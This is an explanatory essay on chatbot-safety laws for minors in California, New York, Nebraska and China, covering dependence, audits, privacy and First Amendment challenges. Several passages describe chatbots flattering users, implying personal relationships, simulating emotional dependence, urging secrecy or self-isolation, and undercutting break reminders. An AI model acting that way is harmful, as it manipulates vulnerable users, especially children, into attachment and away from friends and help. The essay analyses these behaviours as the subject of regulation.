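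Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents if they find a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm. Under the law's text, a company can instead connect the child directly to a crisis line. If it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable.

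Before launching or substantially changing a chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Those risks include psychological harm, but only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable. A child slowly seeing less of their friends may not meet that standard. Adults get few of these protections unless the company chooses not to check ages.

California had considered stricter duties. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which Newsom vetoed, would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of specified harmful behavior. Almost any language model can produce a harmful reply in some conversation, so that test could have excluded nearly all companion chatbots. An earlier draft of Adam's Law, reproduced by CalMatters, would have required that a chatbot not pose an "unreasonable risk" of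 harm to minors. The final version dropped this general duty and kept the specific ones.

### New York's list of unsafe features

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a ban on "unsafe AI companion features" for minors on 28 October 2026. According to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists 12 such features. They include outputs that:

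- suggest the chatbot is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions",
- imply a personal or professional relationship with the user,
- are framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions or emotional appeals",
- "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user",
- encourage the user to keep the conversations secret or to self-isolate.

Eight of New York's 12 definitions begin with the words "generate outputs". New York calls them design features, but most are content category rules that a reviewer could apply to one reply. For example, a chatbot might break the rule against implying a personal relationship the first time it told a teenager "I'm always here if you need to talk". If so, banning the sentence on the first night would also prevent the chatbot from repeating it for ninety nights.

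One clause does concern the system's design. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters that it acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This could make attachment less likely, although memory had little effect on attachment in the four-week trial that tested it. But the clause has no exception for safety, so read literally, it would stop a chatbot from taking into account that a 15-year-old had talked about suicide the night before. The clause seems to need a regulation to address this, which the state attorney general can issue under the law.

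### Two Nebraska bills

Nebraska Legislature's *Saving Human Connection Act* (2026), also called LB 939, would have addressed emotional dependence much more directly. It would have required companies to have "reasonably effective systems" to "detect and prevent emotional dependence by a user on a chatbot", and to put users' psychological well-being ahead of engagement. The duty to prevent dependence would have applied to adults as well as children, regardless of what any reply contained.

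The legislature killed LB 939 by postponing it indefinitely on 17 April 2026, according to BillTrack50. Three days earlier, the governor had signed a narrower law, the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), which requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from making "statements that simulate emotional dependence" to minors. LB 939 addressed a user's dependence on a chatbot. The law that passed instead covers a chatbot pretending to depend on the user, behavior that is much easier to find in a transcript.

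LB 525 also restricts how companies design chatbots. From July 2027, they may not give minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement. An auditor could check compliance without reading any conversations.

The penalties vary widely. Nebraska caps them at $500,000 per company, which a large company could treat as a minor expense. New York allows up to $25,000 per violation. Under Adam's Law, a negligent violation can cost up to $5,000 for each affected child, so a design fault that affected 100,000 children could in principle cost $500 million.

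### China's rules on human-like services

China's earlier rules on generative AI focused on content safety, algorithms and data protection, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. China adopted the final Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and they took effect on 15 July.

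According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026), China's draft rules still ban content that endangers national security or involves obscenity, gambling, violence or illegal religious activities. These bans protect the state as well as the user, and a reviewer can apply most of them to a single reply.

The final Measures also require the two-hour usage reminder and the safety assessment before launch, and they ban designing services to replace real social interaction. Unlike SB 243's reminder, the Chinese one isn't limited to minors. The ban concerns the product's purpose, so a regulator could enforce it using evidence such as internal plans and engagement targets.

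The December draft, which described intervention in more detail, required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly raised suicide, a person had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Such a duty goes beyond the laws in California and New York because it applies to the user's condition even if every reply is acceptable, and it requires the provider to keep monitoring that condition.

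### Whether reminders and disclosures work

SB 243 addresses dependence mostly through reminders and disclosures. The trials of chatbot use give indirect reason to doubt that these will help much, because friendlier models made participants more attached even though they knew they were talking to AI.

Time-based reminders would also miss many of the people in those trials. In the trial run by MIT and OpenAI, even the heaviest users averaged 28 minutes a day, so a three-hour reminder would rarely have appeared. The abstinence trial found benefits among people who mostly used ChatGPT for work, who may never have thought they were spending too long with a companion.

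Information can help in a more limited way. In the experiment by Karny and colleagues, live scores of a chatbot's traits made people's ratings more accurate. But those scores were specific and shown continuously, unlike a notice every few hours, and the experiment measured people's judgments rather than how long they kept talking.

A chatbot can also undermine a break reminder by replying that it has one more thing to say, and many users will probably stay. Adam's Law partly addresses this by requiring measures to stop chatbots from discouraging breaks. Its time limits should be more effective than reminders because they don't rely on the child choosing to stop. However, the daily limit covers only chatbots that one company controls, so a child can switch to another company's app.

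SB 243's annual reports won't show whether reminders work, because companies don't have to report how many users take a break. A simple test would vary the timing of reminders at random and compare how long people keep talking, how well they sleep and how often they see friends. This would be much cheaper than a trial of a new model.

### Vague words and cautious companies

LB 939 defined 13 terms but not "emotional dependence". A company would have had to decide whether the duty covered a widower who talks to a chatbot every evening and is content doing so. New York's law has similar problems. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that several of its categories are broad or undefined, which leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

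The law could also affect chatbots that aren't built for companionship. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version covered tutoring tools, language-learning apps and coding assistants. The final law exempts some narrow tools but still covers systems that give ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language. A tutor that tells a pupil "I think your second draft is better" may have expressed a personal opinion. Because each violation could cost $25,000, a cautious company might make its tutor evasive or exclude minors.

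Supporters can reply that the law often uses general standards. Negligence depends on "reasonable care", and courts have given that phrase meaning over many cases. Regulators can also add detail, as New York's attorney general can. They could define dependence by signs that people can report or companies can measure, such as repeated failed attempts to stop, lost sleep, or giving up contact with friends. A company would then be responsible for reducing the share of users who show these signs, without having to diagnose each user.

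An exact number, such as a one-hour limit, avoids the vagueness and is easy to follow and check, but it treats an hour of French practice the same as an hour with a simulated boyfriend. Adam's Law leaves parents to make that distinction, which works only if a parent has linked an account and knows what the child is doing.

### Compliance on paper

A company could meet many of these duties without making anyone safer. Suppose a platform reports 50,000 crisis referrals in one year and 100,000 in the next. More users may have become suicidal, the classifier may have improved, or it may have begun to flag song lyrics by mistake. The state couldn't tell which had happened, because SB 243 requires companies to report the number of referrals but not the number of users, false alarms or people who contacted a crisis line.

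Adam's Law goes further by requiring independent audits, the first by January 2029 and then every two years. Auditors must check whether the company has set up and followed suitable policies, which could still favor companies with good paperwork. But their reports must also describe how the company tested whether its safeguards worked. A company that relied only on public benchmarks for its risk assessment must explain why it did nothing more.

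The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The attorney general gets a longer summary and can demand the full report for cause, but that report stays confidential. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit before 2032, which probably exempts most specialist companion apps until then. Small companies may struggle to pay for audits, but some of them sell the products that raise the most concern.

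OpenAI supports the law, and Lecher quotes its statement that the law combines "strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". OpenAI may support the law because it agrees with it, or because it expects to comply without changing much.

### Monitoring and privacy

To detect dependence, a company has to track a user's behavior over weeks or months, and it can still hold those records after it stops keeping its promises about them. Character.AI planned to sell the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general opposed the plan. Character.AI has since said that it won't transfer the data of users under 18.

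Safety laws can add to these records. Adam's Law requires companies to keep, for at least three years, some conversations that indicate a risk of self-harm. The Daily Journal article *California's companion-chatbot law may be creating discoverable records in family law cases* raises the possibility that records created under SB 243 will end up in court. Someone who fears that a former spouse's lawyer will read their chats may be less willing to confide suicidal thoughts.

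Legislators can limit the harm to privacy. Adam's Law bans the sale of children's personal information gathered through a chatbot, and SB 243 keeps personal details out of the annual reports. Nebraska's LB 525 requires written consent before anyone sells a farmer's agricultural data, but its chatbot sections have no equivalent rule for conversations.

Companies can meet many design duties without monitoring what people write. For example, they can turn off notifications or end a session after an hour. They can also survey a random sample of willing users to find out whether a new version makes people more dependent. Privacy is therefore a weak objection to design duties in general, though it is a strong objection to a duty to detect each dependent user, as in LB 939.

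### When a court treats a design rule as a speech rule

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, passed in 2022, shows how a design law can fail in court. It required online services that children were likely to use to assess whether a new feature could expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce that risk. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that this duty probably violated the First Amendment because it required companies to give opinions on harmful content and pushed them to censor it for the state.

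The appeals court was less certain about other parts of the law, such as its limits on data collection and manipulative interfaces, and returned them to the trial judge. She blocked the whole law again in March 2025. According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 243 from that year, the blocked law was still in litigation.

Adam's Law also requires a risk assessment, but it covers harm from using a chatbot rather than harm from exposure to harmful material, which makes it easier to defend. A challenger could still argue that a chatbot causes psychological harm mostly through words, so a company can't assess the harm without judging speech. The time limits and notification settings are easier to defend than the risk assessment because they apply whatever the chatbot writes.

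New York's law is more exposed to a First Amendment challenge, since most of its definitions describe outputs. The fact that it protects only minors may not be a sufficient defense, because in 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. Flattery seems at least as hard to ban as simulated violence, although a chatbot that flatters one child every day differs from a game that is the same for everyone.

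Even warnings can face this objection. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports that NetChoice is challenging mental health labels on social media as forced speech. Courts generally give states more room to make companies state plain facts than disputed opinions. A notice that a chatbot is AI should therefore be easier to defend than a warning that it may damage a teenager's mental health, even though the warning is more informative about the risk.

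If a court strikes down one provision of Adam's Law or New York's law, the others can stay in force. In California, a court could reject the rule on flattery and keep the time limits, notification settings and audits. New York's law would have much less left without its rules on outputs, though the 12-hour limit on personal information would remain.
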